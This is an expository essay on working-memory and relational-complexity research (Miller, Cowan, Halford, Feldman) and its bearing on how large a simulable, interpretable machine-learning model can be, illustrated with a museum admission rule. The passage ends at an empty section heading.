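# Human limits on following logical rules, and what they imply for the size of interpretable models

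## What it means for a person to simulate a model

A machine-learning model is simulable when a person can use its rules or parameters to work out its output for a given input in reasonable time. A person can do this with a short checklist but not with a neural network that has billions of weights. How large a model can get before people can't follow it depends as much on people as on the model. Psychologists have found that people keep only a few items in mind at once, and that logical rules become harder for people as the shortest way to state them gets longer. Some machine-learning researchers have concluded that a model has to stay below a certain size to be interpretable, meaning that a person can understand how it works.

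A very small model might have three yes/no features and the rule "if a then b, otherwise c". Its output is the value of b when a is yes, and the value of c when a is no. Suppose a program learned this rule from a museum's door records, where a means "it is the weekend", b means "the visitor has a booking" and c means "the visitor is a member". The rule would then mean that the museum lets in people with bookings at weekends and members on other days.

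Suppose a visitor arrives on a Tuesday with a booking but no membership. It is not the weekend, so a person following the rule skips b and goes to c. The visitor is not a member, so the output is no. The person needed two look-ups and did not have to check the booking.

### Lipton's definition

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the standard definition and calls the property simulatability. Lipton's strict version is that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. The working version is that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. The working version is less demanding, since someone doing long division on paper can complete every step without holding the whole calculation in mind.

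Lipton left what counts as a "reasonable" time to judgement, but thought human cognition limited enough that the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude". That is still a wide range, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. Lipton distinguished it from decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense by itself, and from an understanding of the training algorithm. If someone renamed the museum's three features x14, x3 and x27, a reader could run the rule just as easily but would have no idea what it was about.

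Lipton also pointed out that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. In a decision tree, size can grow much faster than this computation, because a reader answers one question at each split and follows only one path to an output. A tree with two branches at every split and ten questions on each path has 2,047 nodes. Increasing the number of questions on each path to twenty doubles the reader's work on one case, but the tree then has about two million nodes.

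The work of simulating a decision tree can also vary from one input to another. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a tree in which one input reaches its output after 5 branchings and another after 10. The shorter route takes 17 operations and the longer one 32, counting every comparison and memory access. A tree's size alone therefore doesn't determine how much work a person must do to simulate it on a given input.

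Whether the number of nodes in a tree or the length of its paths matters more for people is an empirical question. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) said it was unclear which of the two designers should worry about more, though they found it hard to imagine anyone finding a 5,000-node tree as interpretable as a 5-node one. They are surely right if the reader has to understand the whole tree, but following a single case through a well-balanced tree of that size never takes more than twelve questions.

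Under the looser definition in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a model is simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. A museum guard who had stood at the door for a year might pass that test without ever having seen the rule. Arguments about model size require the stricter definition, because someone who predicts from experience may not be carrying out the model at all.

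### One rule in several forms

As a decision tree, the museum rule starts with a, then goes to b if the answer is "yes" or c if it is "no". These three questions and the four leaves, which are the end points that hold the outputs, make seven nodes. Every visitor's case takes exactly two questions.

Logicians would write the rule as a formula. A literal is one appearance of a yes/no feature or of its negation, so "a" is a literal and so is "not a". A formula in disjunctive normal form consists of alternatives joined by "or", each of them a list of literals joined by "and". The museum rule becomes:

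(a and b) or (not a and c)

This formula has four literals. Another formula in disjunctive normal form expresses the same rule by listing all four combinations of features that admit a visitor, with three literals each, for a total of twelve. The number of literals therefore depends on how the rule is written, unless we always count those in the shortest equivalent formula. Psychologists call that count the rule's Boolean complexity.

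A decision set is a collection of separate if-then rules with no fixed order. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat it as another name for disjunctive normal form, in which the output is yes if at least one rule applies. The museum's decision set has two rules, "if a and b, admit" and "if not a and c, admit", and everyone else stays out. The Tuesday visitor fails the first rule at a, then meets "not a" in the second rule but fails at c. The reader needs three checks to answer no, where the tree took two. With a hundred such rules, a reader has to find a failed condition in every rule before answering no.

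The rules in a decision set can also conflict. Suppose the museum's set contained "if a and not b, refuse" and "if c, admit". If a member without a booking arrives on Saturday, both rules apply. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, note that a set with this kind of overlap does not define a single output for every input, so a person could follow each rule perfectly and still have no answer. A decision list avoids the problem by putting the rules in order and using the first one that applies.

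A linear model instead gives each feature a weight. The reader adds up the weights of the features that are present, and the output is yes if the total reaches a threshold. No linear model on a, b and c can reproduce the museum rule. The museum admits a weekend visitor who has only a booking and a weekday visitor who has only a membership. It refuses a weekend visitor who has only a membership and a weekday visitor who has only a booking. Each pair of visitors contains a, b and c once, so the two pairs have the same combined score whatever the weights are. But the rule requires the admitted pair to have a higher combined score, because both admitted visitors must reach the threshold and both refused visitors must fall short of it.

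A linear model using only a, b and c can match the rule on at most seven of the eight possible inputs. Giving b a weight of 2 and a and c a weight of 1 each, with a threshold of 3, gives the right answer for every visitor except the weekday member without a booking. Researchers call this kind of agreement fidelity, meaning how often a simplified model gives the same output as the model it stands for. Adding a fourth feature, d, for "a and b" allows a linear model to match the rule exactly, by admitting visitors when c − a + 2d is at least 1.

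In a linear model, Lipton's two kinds of simulatability are nearly the same, since every nonzero weight can affect any prediction. This is why people who want interpretable linear models make them sparse, with most weights set to zero.

The size of a model therefore depends on the form it is written in. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014), model size means the number of coefficients for a linear model, the number of leaves for a tree and the number of rules for a rule-based model. By that standard, the museum rule has size 4 as a tree, size 2 as a decision set and size 3 as the linear model with the added feature. Any of these forms can also grow too large for a person to follow, which is why Lipton denied that any of them is interpretable in itself.

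### Learning, recalling, applying and answering "what if"

Experiments on people and rules also differ in what participants have to do. In some, participants are not shown the rule and have to learn it from examples.

To learn the museum's rule from examples, an observer stands at the door and watches who gets in. Three yes/no features give eight kinds of visitor, and the museum could admit or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the observer has seen what happens to four different kinds of visitor, 16 rules still fit. Someone who can read the rule doesn't have to search for it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) therefore places two constraints on a machine-made theory meant to help people, one on the number of hypotheses a human learner would have to search and one on the mental effort of applying the theory. Psychologists who study teaching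 make a similar distinction. In *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, Williams and Roop (2025) gave participants both a stated rule with chosen examples and practice with feedback but no rule. They reversed the order in a second experiment to see what the instruction contributed.

A person who has seen the rule but can no longer look at it has to remember it as well as keep track of the case. Rudin and colleagues mention practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice who need to memorise their model. The effect of removing the model from view seems to depend on its form. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that people who had worked with a decision tree predicted outputs more accurately when it was on the screen, while those who had worked with linear weights did about as well either way.

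Applying a rule while it is in view is the task closest to Lipton's definition. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this forward simulation. A person gets an explanation and an input and has to produce the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Because the rule is on the page, the person has much less to remember. Halfway through the museum tree, a reader needs to know only which branch to look at.

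Still, people apply rules less strictly than a computer does. In the experiments in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, participants received a perfectly predictive rule and some examples of it. When they classified new items, similarity to the examples influenced their answers, even when this caused errors. A mistake in forward simulation therefore does not always mean that the rule was too big.

Counterfactual tasks involve changes to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim would have people say what must change for the model to give some desired output. Lage and colleagues named a change and asked whether it would alter the correctness of a recommendation, and Slack and colleagues asked for the new output after a small change. Each of these tasks involves more than forward simulation with a different input. To tell whether the Tuesday visitor would have got in on Saturday, the reader has to look at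 b, the one feature that the original run skipped. The reader could also be asked which single change would have let the visitor in. Coming at the weekend or having a membership would have been enough, while giving up the booking would have changed nothing. A reader with no shortcut has to try each feature in turn, so a model with n yes/no features can require n more runs.

A reader can follow a path correctly without learning which conditions mattered. In the museum tree, the path for a Saturday visitor with both a booking and a membership begins with the day of the week, though anyone with both gets in on any day. In larger trees, a path can include superfluous conditions, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that there is no limit to how many.

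Evidence about one of these tasks need not carry over to another. People who fail to learn a rule from examples may only have trouble finding it, and might follow the same rule easily if it were written down. Forgetting a rule also tells us little about how well someone can apply it with the text in front of them. Even when people see the same material, forward and counterfactual questions can favour different explanations. In the user tests of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, helped people with both kinds of question on tabular data, but no method definitely helped with both on text. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports that robust explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly, worked best for counterfactual questions. For forward questions, sparse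 explanations worked as well as faithful ones without time pressure, and better with it.

Results sometimes carry over from one task to another. Lage and colleagues found that the same kinds of added complexity caused trouble in both their forward and counterfactual tasks, though nobody could have assumed this beforehand. More caution is needed with some recent studies that use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains that they do so because human studies are hard to scale. Such studies may be useful for comparing explanations, but they do not measure human memory.

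### The argument about size

The argument for a maximum model size goes like this:

1. People can hold only so much in mind at once.
2. To simulate a model, a person has to hold it in mind.
3. So a simulable model has a maximum size.

The opening premise is usually supported by the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which keeps a little information available while a person thinks. Rudin and colleagues cite Miller's "7±2" as a reason to prefer sparse models, though they add that more sparsity does not always mean more interpretability. Lage and colleagues read Miller as suggesting some capacity limit on explanations, but left the question of how sparse an explanation should be to experiments. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), on models that use typical examples as explanations, warns that too many examples will exceed a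 lay user's working memory, and calls for experiments to establish a counterpart to Miller's number for models of tabular data.

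## How many items and interacting variables people can hold in mind

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment, neither of which involved following rules. In one, people identified single tones, tastes or positions. In the other, they repeated back lists they had just heard. Both gave results close to seven, but Miller argued that the match was a coincidence.

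### Identifying tones and repeating lists

Psychologists call the identification task absolute judgment. In one experiment, the psychologist Irwin Pollack numbered a set of tones, played them one at a time and asked listeners for the number of each. Listeners never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, often confused five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen.

Miller measured the results in bits, where one bit is the information a person needs to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each extra bit doubles the number of alternatives. However many tones Pollack used, the listeners' answers never carried more than about 2.5 bits, which is enough to sort tones into about six classes without error. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 had little effect on this limit. Someone who could tell apart five high tones in one series and five low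 tones in another still got confused when all ten were in the same series.

Other researchers had run the same kind of experiment with other materials, and Miller put their results side by side:

| What people identified | Bits | Categories without error |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | about 10 |
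| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | about 24 |
| Tones that differed in six ways | 7.2 | about 150 |

For things that varied in only one way, the average across all the studies was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, and individual results ranged from 3 to 15 categories. People do better when things differ in several ways at once, as faces and words do, but each added difference helps less than it would alone. Locating a dot in a square takes two judgments of position, which would carry 6.5 bits if people made them separately, but people managed only 4.6 bits.

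Memory span is the longest list a person can repeat back in order, and for many materials it is also about seven items. Miller at first supposed that memory, like absolute judgment, held a fixed amount of information. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits. If that were the limit, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, at about ten bits per word.

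Hayes tested how many items people could repeat from memory by reading lists aloud at one item per second. People could repeat about nine binary digits or about five words. Switching from digits to words raised the information they held from 9 bits to 50, while the number of items changed much less. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and got essentially the same result.

Miller concluded that absolute judgment is limited by the number of bits and immediate memory by the number of items, which he called chunks. He wrote that treating the two as aspects of one process was "a fundamental mistake". We can infer little about model size directly from either limit, because participants in these experiments did not have to work anything out from the items.

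### How recoding raises the span

A chunk is a group of elements that a person remembers as one item, and what forms a chunk depends on what the person has learned. Miller's example was a telegraph operator who at first hears every dot and dash separately. With practice, the operator hears letters, then words, then whole phrases, and can remember far more of a message in the same number of chunks.

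Sidney Smith, another psychologist, tested how much deliberate recoding could help people remember. The eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110 are about twice as many as people can normally repeat. If they are split into groups of three and each group is replaced with a digit from 0 to 7, they become 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6. Six digits are easy to remember, and anyone who knows the code can turn them back into the original eighteen.

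Smith's twenty participants could repeat about nine binary digits, or seven digits from 0 to 7. Each then spent five or ten minutes studying one of four recoding schemes, which grouped the binary digits in twos, threes, fours or fives. Every scheme raised the span for binary digits, but by less than the arithmetic predicted. Miller explained the shortfall by saying that people have to translate almost automatically, or they lose part of the next group while still working on the last one. Smith then practised each scheme thoroughly himself and was able to repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

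The same line of a model may therefore be one chunk for one reader and five for another. A cardiologist can treat "heart failure" as one chunk, while a student may have to think about what it involves. Smith's results also suggest that a name coined for a particular model and learned a few minutes ago will save readers less effort than a name they have used for years.

### From seven chunks to four

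Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is three to five chunks, averaging about four. In an ordinary memory-span test, people can silently repeat the list and group the digits, so someone who hears seven digits may store them as a group of three and a group of four. The traditional estimate of seven therefore reflects both storage capacity and the use of these strategies. To measure capacity alone, an experimenter has to know how many chunks the person is holding.

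Cowan proposed several ways to limit the strategies people use to memorise items. One is to overload people with a large array shown all at once, or with a spoken list played while they attend to something else, so that they have no time to rehearse or group the items before the test. Another is to have them repeat a single word while the list is coming in, which stops them from rehearsing it. Experimenters can also use the same few items on every trial and ask for them in order, which leaves people with fewer ways to memorise them.

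Other evidence is that people suddenly become slower or make more errors when a task requires them to hold more than about four items in mind. Miller had described a similar change with dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, although people made no mistakes with up to five or six dots. Cowan also pointed to indirect signs, such as people's tendency to recall long lists in clusters of about four.

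These estimates depend on what counts as a chunk. Cowan defined a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker associations to the other chunks in use. Twelve letters such as "fbicbsibmirs" are hard to remember until someone notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. A person who then recalls all twelve has shown a capacity of at least four chunks. Cowan noted that the example is imperfect because the FBI and the IRS are both government agencies and CBS and IBM are both large companies, so remembering one name might help a person remember another.

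The definition allows a circular argument. A defender of the four-chunk limit can say that people who recall seven items must have grouped some, and that people who recall four must not have. Cowan conceded that few researchers had measured chunks directly, though they could look at timing, because people recite the items within a chunk quickly and pause between chunks. The main defence was that experiments that prevented grouping in quite different ways gave similar estimates. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a separate count of the chunks would be.

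The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, a report on a November 2024 meeting inspired by Cowan's work, still gives the adult limit as three to five discrete things.

Cowan excluded two kinds of task that matter a good deal for simulable models. Cowan left out tasks in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can empty their memory and refill it. Someone reading a rule from a page can do this too, so a rule with twenty conditions doesn't automatically exceed a four-chunk limit. Cowan also left out tasks in which people must store items and intermediate results in the same limited space. One such task, comparing each item in a series with the one n places earlier, is hard even when n is 3. Someone adding up a linear model's weights without paper has the same problem, and may run out of room well before four features.

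### Fixed slots, shared resources and mixed-up items

Psychologists also disagree about whether memory has a fixed number of places. On the slots theory, each item takes one place and is remembered precisely. Once the places are full, people lose the remaining items and have to guess. On the resource theory, people can store any number of items, but the items share a limited resource, so people remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

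Suppose someone glimpses eight coloured squares and then has to pick the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. If memory has four slots, about half the answers should be accurate and the other half guesses. If memory is instead a resource shared among all the squares, every answer should be somewhat off. These predictions are hard to tell apart because a very imprecise memory can look just like a guess.

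Whether working memory has a fixed number of slots or is a shared resource would affect how to choose a maximum model size. If it has slots, people should cope until a step needs more items than they have slots, and then fail abruptly. If it is a shared resource, errors would increase gradually as items are added, and the size limit would depend on how many errors are acceptable.

Chunking, or combining items into larger units, complicates both theories of storage. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) models a circuit of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, brain areas involved in working memory, in which chunking raises the effective capacity. On this account, the number of items people seem to hold depends partly on how they have combined them, whichever theory is correct. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) describes growing agreement that the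 limit comes from limited attention. How to define and measure that attention is still in dispute.

A third position is that people mostly remember the items but forget where each one belongs. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave participants word lists of different lengths and tested them on a randomly chosen word. Participants made more errors on longer lists, but most of their wrong answers were other words from the same list, and they very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. Oberauer analyzed the responses with two statistical models, one treating memory as all-or-nothing and the other allowing its strength to vary. Under both, longer lists impaired memory for the links between words and places but not memory for the words themselves.

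If people remember rules the way they remember lists, a guard would probably remember that bookings and memberships matter in the museum rule but forget which one goes with weekends. Counting features would miss this difficulty, which comes from the links between them.

Keeping the rule in view helps with forgetting, but probably doesn't remove all the difficulty of following it. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* (2013) proposes that interference between temporary links limits how complex a new structure people can build in their heads. Its evidence includes tests in which people build such structures while all the information stays visible. Although these tests require no memorising, they correlate closely with ordinary measures of working memory and predict reasoning ability very well. This evidence is only correlational, but it counts against the idea that writing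 a rule down makes working memory irrelevant.

### Variables that people must relate in one step

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argued in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that the important limit is on how many variables a person can relate to one another at the same time, rather than on how many items they can store. They illustrated the difference with adding 79 and 86 in one's head. A person has to store the partial result while working on the tens. But to add 9 and 6, they have to use both numbers together, and simply remembering them isn't enough.

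Halford and colleagues measured complexity by the number of things a relation connects. "Bigger than" is binary because it connects two things. A choice of restaurant that depends only on money is also binary, since it links an amount of money to a restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, but mostly when we have plenty to spend, then money, importance and restaurant form a ternary relation. If hunger makes us extravagant too, but only when we aren't really poor, the relation has four variables and is quaternary. They put the adult limit at about one quaternary relation at a time and called it a soft limit.

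The length of a task does not matter on this measure. A task is as complex as its most complex step, assuming that people use the least demanding strategy available to them. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but no single step is demanding. By contrast, the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words and is very hard to understand. A reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept, and also who was on the receiving end of the first two, before any part of it is settled. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

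People can bring a problem under the limit in two ways. One, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation, is to split the problem into smaller steps and do them in turn. Their example is a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Counting back five days from Friday gives Sunday as the day before yesterday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The steps are easy, and most of the effort goes into finding them. A decision tree spares the reader that effort because it specifies what to look at first and where to go next.

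The museum rule relates three features to an output, so it has four variables, which is the proposed limit. Someone reading it as a tree never has to relate all four at once, because they answer the two questions one after the other.

The other way is conceptual chunking, or combining several variables into one. For example, we can treat "weekend visitor with a booking" as a single kind of visitor. This reduces the load but hides the relations between the variables inside the chunk. Someone who knows only that a person is not a "weekend visitor with a booking" can't tell whether the person came on a weekday, had no booking, or both, and so can't tell what would change the answer.

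As with chunks, the theory is hard to test because people use different strategies for the same task, and even one person may switch. If somebody handles a problem with five variables, a defender of the theory can say that the person found a way to split it. Halford and colleagues accepted that researchers must find out which strategy people use. A fair test would need a task that people can't easily split.

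### The 2005 experiment

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested how well people could interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting such data, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their failures.

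Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, with an incomplete description. Participants had to choose the wording that made the description fit the graph. Every variable had two values.

A made-up example shows what the task required. Suppose the bars show how much people like each cake on a scale of ten:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Difference |
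|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Among plain cakes, people prefer fresh to frozen by 1 point for chocolate and by 3 points for carrot. The preference for fresh cake grows by 2 points from chocolate to carrot, which is a two-way interaction. Among iced cakes it grows by 5 points, and this difference between plain and iced cakes is a three-way interaction. Seeing it requires considering icing, flavour and freshness together. In a four-way interaction, the difference between 2 and 5 would depend on another variable, such as whether the cake is low in fat.

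Problems with more variables also have more bars and more words, so the researchers tried to limit the effect of these differences on the results. They compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, since both displays have eight bars in total. They likewise compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way interactions. They also worded the descriptions so that readers could treat the lowest-level difference, such as the preference for fresh over frozen, as a single unit.

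Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On a five-way interaction, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell along with their performance. The researchers concluded that a structure with four variables is at the limit of what people can process. In the University of Queensland's announcement of the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalled participants saying of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

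Halford also warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simpler version of a task and so make the wrong decision. Similarly, a reader who can't keep track of an interaction in a model may leave out a condition and still produce an answer, and nobody could tell from the answer alone that the reader had followed a different rule.

The experiment is good evidence that interactions get hard very quickly, even for people who read such graphs professionally. Halford's stronger claim, that humans can conceive of at most four dimensions, is a lot to conclude from 30 people and one kind of problem. The descriptions must express differences between differences, so some of the difficulty at higher orders may come from the language. The design also discourages people from splitting the problem into smaller parts but doesn't prevent it. Someone with a pencil and the heights of the bars could do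 it all by subtraction, with 7 subtractions for a three-way interaction, 15 for a four-way and 31 for a five-way. This would be tedious, but each subtraction would be easy. A person could finish the calculation without ever seeing the whole pattern, much as Lipton's working definition of simulatability allows.

The two papers also count variables differently, so the number four means something different in each. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable, so an experiment with two independent variables is a ternary relation, and a four-way interaction would involve five variables. The 2005 paper describes a four-way interaction as having four variables. For a model, the 1998 count suggests a limit of about three interacting features and an output, while the 2005 count allows four features. With yes/no features, this raises the number of possible inputs from 8 to 16.

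The limit does not seem entirely fixed either. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022) describes an experiment in which 86 college students did a similar task with graphs about buying cakes. Beforehand, 42 of them thought up analogies between distant subjects, while the other 44 only evaluated such analogies. The study concluded that generating distant analogies makes it easier to integrate relations. If a short warm-up can help, practice with a particular kind of model may help too, though the graph task is quite different from working with a model.

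### A long checklist and a short rule

Suppose the museum gives its guard a list of twenty conditions, or literals, that every visitor must meet, such as having a ticket for today, carrying no large bag and bringing no food. The guard checks them one by one and turns the visitor away at the first failure. The guard does not need to remember earlier results, because a visitor who is still being checked has passed everything so far. Ten more conditions would take more time and give the guard more chances to skip a line, but no single check would be harder.

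Now suppose the museum has a much shorter rule. Visitors need a booking if it is the weekend or there is a special exhibition, but not if both are true. Otherwise they need a membership. This rule has only four features, but how much each one matters depends on the others. A booking helps on a Saturday only when there is no exhibition, and on a Tuesday only when there is one. To see the whole rule at once, the guard would have to relate five variables by the 1998 count: the day, the exhibition, the booking, the membership and the decision.

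The guard can still apply the rule to one visitor without much trouble, again by segmentation. On a Saturday during an exhibition, both conditions are true, so the visitor needs a membership and the booking is irrelevant.

When people have to combine the items on a list, length and interaction can each make the other harder to handle. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* (2021) tested reasoning from statements that compare people, such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". Accuracy was lower with three statements than with two, and lower when each statement compared people on two qualities instead of one. Together, the two changes reduced accuracy by more than their separate effects would predict. The guard's twenty checks avoid this problem only because they are independent of one another.

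The museum could make the short rule easier to follow by defining "booking days" as the days when a booking counts. The guard would then check bookings on those days and memberships on all others, with one fewer variable to think about. But if a visitor asked whether a booking would still be enough after the exhibition closed, the guard would have to go back to the definition.

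## Feldman's experiments on the difficulty of logical rules

Rules that use the same number of features can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins showed this in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), using rules that divided eight objects into two groups of four. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that a rule's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest formula, and tested this on 41 types of rule.

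### Six ways to divide eight objects

Shepard and colleagues used objects that varied in three yes/no features, such as shape, colour and size. Three features give eight objects, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them to form a category. Many of these categories have the same structure. For example, "the black objects" and "the large objects" differ only in which single feature defines them. If we ignore such differences in labelling, only six types remain (Vigo, 2009, *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*).

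Logicians have a shorthand for writing these rules. In it, ab means "a and b", a + b means "a or b", and a' means "not a". Feldman gave these formulas for the six types:

| Type | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I | a' | a is no |
| II | ab + a'b' | a and b have the same value |
| III | a'(bc)' + ab'c | if c is yes, b must be no; otherwise a must be no |
| IV | a'(bc)' + ab'c' | at least two of the three features are no |
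| V | a'(bc)' + abc | a is no, but the answer is reversed when b and c are both yes |
| VI | a(b'c + bc') + a'(b'c' + bc) | an even number of features are yes |

The museum rule, "if a then b, otherwise c", belongs to Type III. One feature determines which of the other two matters.

In Shepard and colleagues' first study, participants saw one object at a time and guessed which group it belonged to, until they had learned the category. The researchers counted each person's errors. Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. Type VI was the hardest.

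Several theories in which people learn by associating single features with a category, or by generalising from similar objects, predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III to V. In Type II, knowing just one feature doesn't help, since half of the objects with that feature are members and so are half of the objects without it. In Types III, IV and V, someone who looks only at a will classify six of the eight objects correctly. But Type II uses only two features, which might make it easier. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learned to attend to those two features and ignore the third.

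The original study had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the main task with 120 undergraduates, each of whom learned two of the six types. The objects were squares or triangles, large or small, filled with solid or dotted lines. After each answer, participants saw on the computer whether they were right. They continued until they had classified all eight objects correctly four times in a row or had done 400 trials.

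The order of difficulty was the same. On average, people made about 4 errors in learning Type I, 13 for Type II, 24 to 30 for Types III, IV and V, and 57 for Type VI. The differences among Types III, IV and V were not statistically significant. Still, 36 of the 40 people who tried Type VI learned it within the 400 trials.

Counting interacting variables would miss a difference in these results. Types III to VI all relate three features to an output, so Halford and colleagues' 1998 method would count four variables in each. Yet people made about twice as many errors on Type VI as on the other three. A supporter of that method could reply that people split the easier rules into parts. For example, they might learn Type V as "a is no" plus two exceptions, and Nosofsky and colleagues did find that people made the most errors on those exceptions. Type VI has no similar shortcut, because each of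 the three features is useless without the other two.

The order of difficulty varies with the instructions, the objects and the learners. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reviews experiments in which Type II was no easier than Types III to V. Kurtz and other colleagues had found that Type II was easier only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or to attend to particular features. When the objects differed in brightness, hue and saturation, which people find hard to judge separately, Type II was harder than Types III to V. It was also harder for rhesus monkeys, and it was the hardest of the four types given to young children.

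Feldman's explanation therefore applies mainly to adults who can tell the features apart and are looking for a rule. This restriction matters less for people reading a model, because a model's features usually have separate names and the reader knows there is a rule.

### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman's measure is Boolean complexity, the number of literals in the shortest formula equivalent to a rule. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not", and it can have nested brackets, so it need not be in disjunctive normal form.

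The formula ab + ab' has four literals. Both alternatives contain a, so we can factor it out and write a(b + b'). The part in brackets means "b or not b", which is true of every object, so we can delete it. That leaves a, so the rule has a complexity of 1. Someone who learned it as "a with b, or a without b" would be keeping track of b even though it makes no difference.

The formula ab + a'b' also has four literals, but its two alternatives share none, so we can't factor anything out. We also can't drop either feature, because whether a should be yes depends on b. The rule's complexity is therefore 4.

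The same method works for the six types. We can write any type in full by listing its four members with three literals each, so every type starts with 12 literals. The types differ in how much we can shorten the list.

For Type II, the full list is a'b'c' + a'b'c + abc' + abc. The first two members differ only in c, so they reduce to a'b'. The last two also differ only in c and reduce to ab. The result, a'b' + ab, has four literals.

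For Type V, the list is a'b'c' + a'b'c + a'bc' + abc. The first three members are all the objects without a, except the one with both b and c, so we can write them as a'(bc)', which has three literals. Adding abc brings the total to six.

The formula for Type VI hardly shortens. We can drop a feature only when two members differ only in that feature, and no two members of Type VI differ in just one feature. Grouping the members with a in one bracket and those without it in another saves just two literals, leaving ten.

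Feldman's published values for the six types are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match Shepard and colleagues' order of difficulty, including the tie among Types III, IV and V. Finding the shortest formula can take an impractical amount of computation, so Feldman used approximate methods, and some of the values are too high. For example, the museum rule is of Type III but needs only four literals rather than six.

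A match with six types is weak evidence for a general law, especially when the order of difficulty was known in advance and three of the types are tied. Feldman therefore tested the idea on many more rules.

### The amoeba experiments

Feldman grouped rules into families by the number of features and the number of objects in the smaller class. Shepard and colleagues' six types are the family with three features and four objects in the smaller class. Feldman tested that family and five others, which together contain all 41 types of rule with three or four features and two, three or four objects in the smaller class.

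The objects were drawings of amoebas that varied in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Feldman told participants that they would see examples of a new species and should learn to recognise it. A screen then showed every possible amoeba at once, 8 when three features varied or 16 when four did. Members of the species were in the upper half, labelled as examples, and the rest were in the lower half, labelled as non-examples.

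The screen stayed up for 5 seconds per object in the smaller class, 10 to 20 seconds in total. Feldman chose these times to make the six families about equally hard overall. The computer then showed the same amoebas one at a time in random order, and participants pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species. They then moved on to the next species.

Each family had its own group of between 20 and 57 participants, 215 people in all. Participants saw every type in their family, and in some families they went through the set several times so that the sessions would be about equally long. Each person learned 48 species in the smallest family and 38 in the largest, which had 19 types. Every new species used a random assignment of features, so shading might be decisive in one and irrelevant in the next. This kept any one conspicuous feature from making a particular type look easy.

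Participants also saw most types in two versions. The species was the smaller class in the "Up" version and the larger class in the "Down" version. With three features and two objects in the smaller class, for example, a species had two members in the Up version and six in the Down version. The six original types have four members and four non-members, so they have only one version. The shortest formulas for the Up and Down versions of a type have the same number of literals, because one rule is the negation of the other. Any difference in accuracy between the versions must therefore come from something other than formula length.

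Feldman used the two versions to explain why people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b", although both rules have two literals. Earlier psychologists had established this difference, and many took it as evidence that logical length doesn't determine difficulty. Of the four combinations of two features, "a and b" picks out one and "a or b" picks out three, so the rules are the Up and Down versions of the same type. A general preference for learning the smaller class would explain the difference without any special difficulty with "or".

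### How well length predicted accuracy

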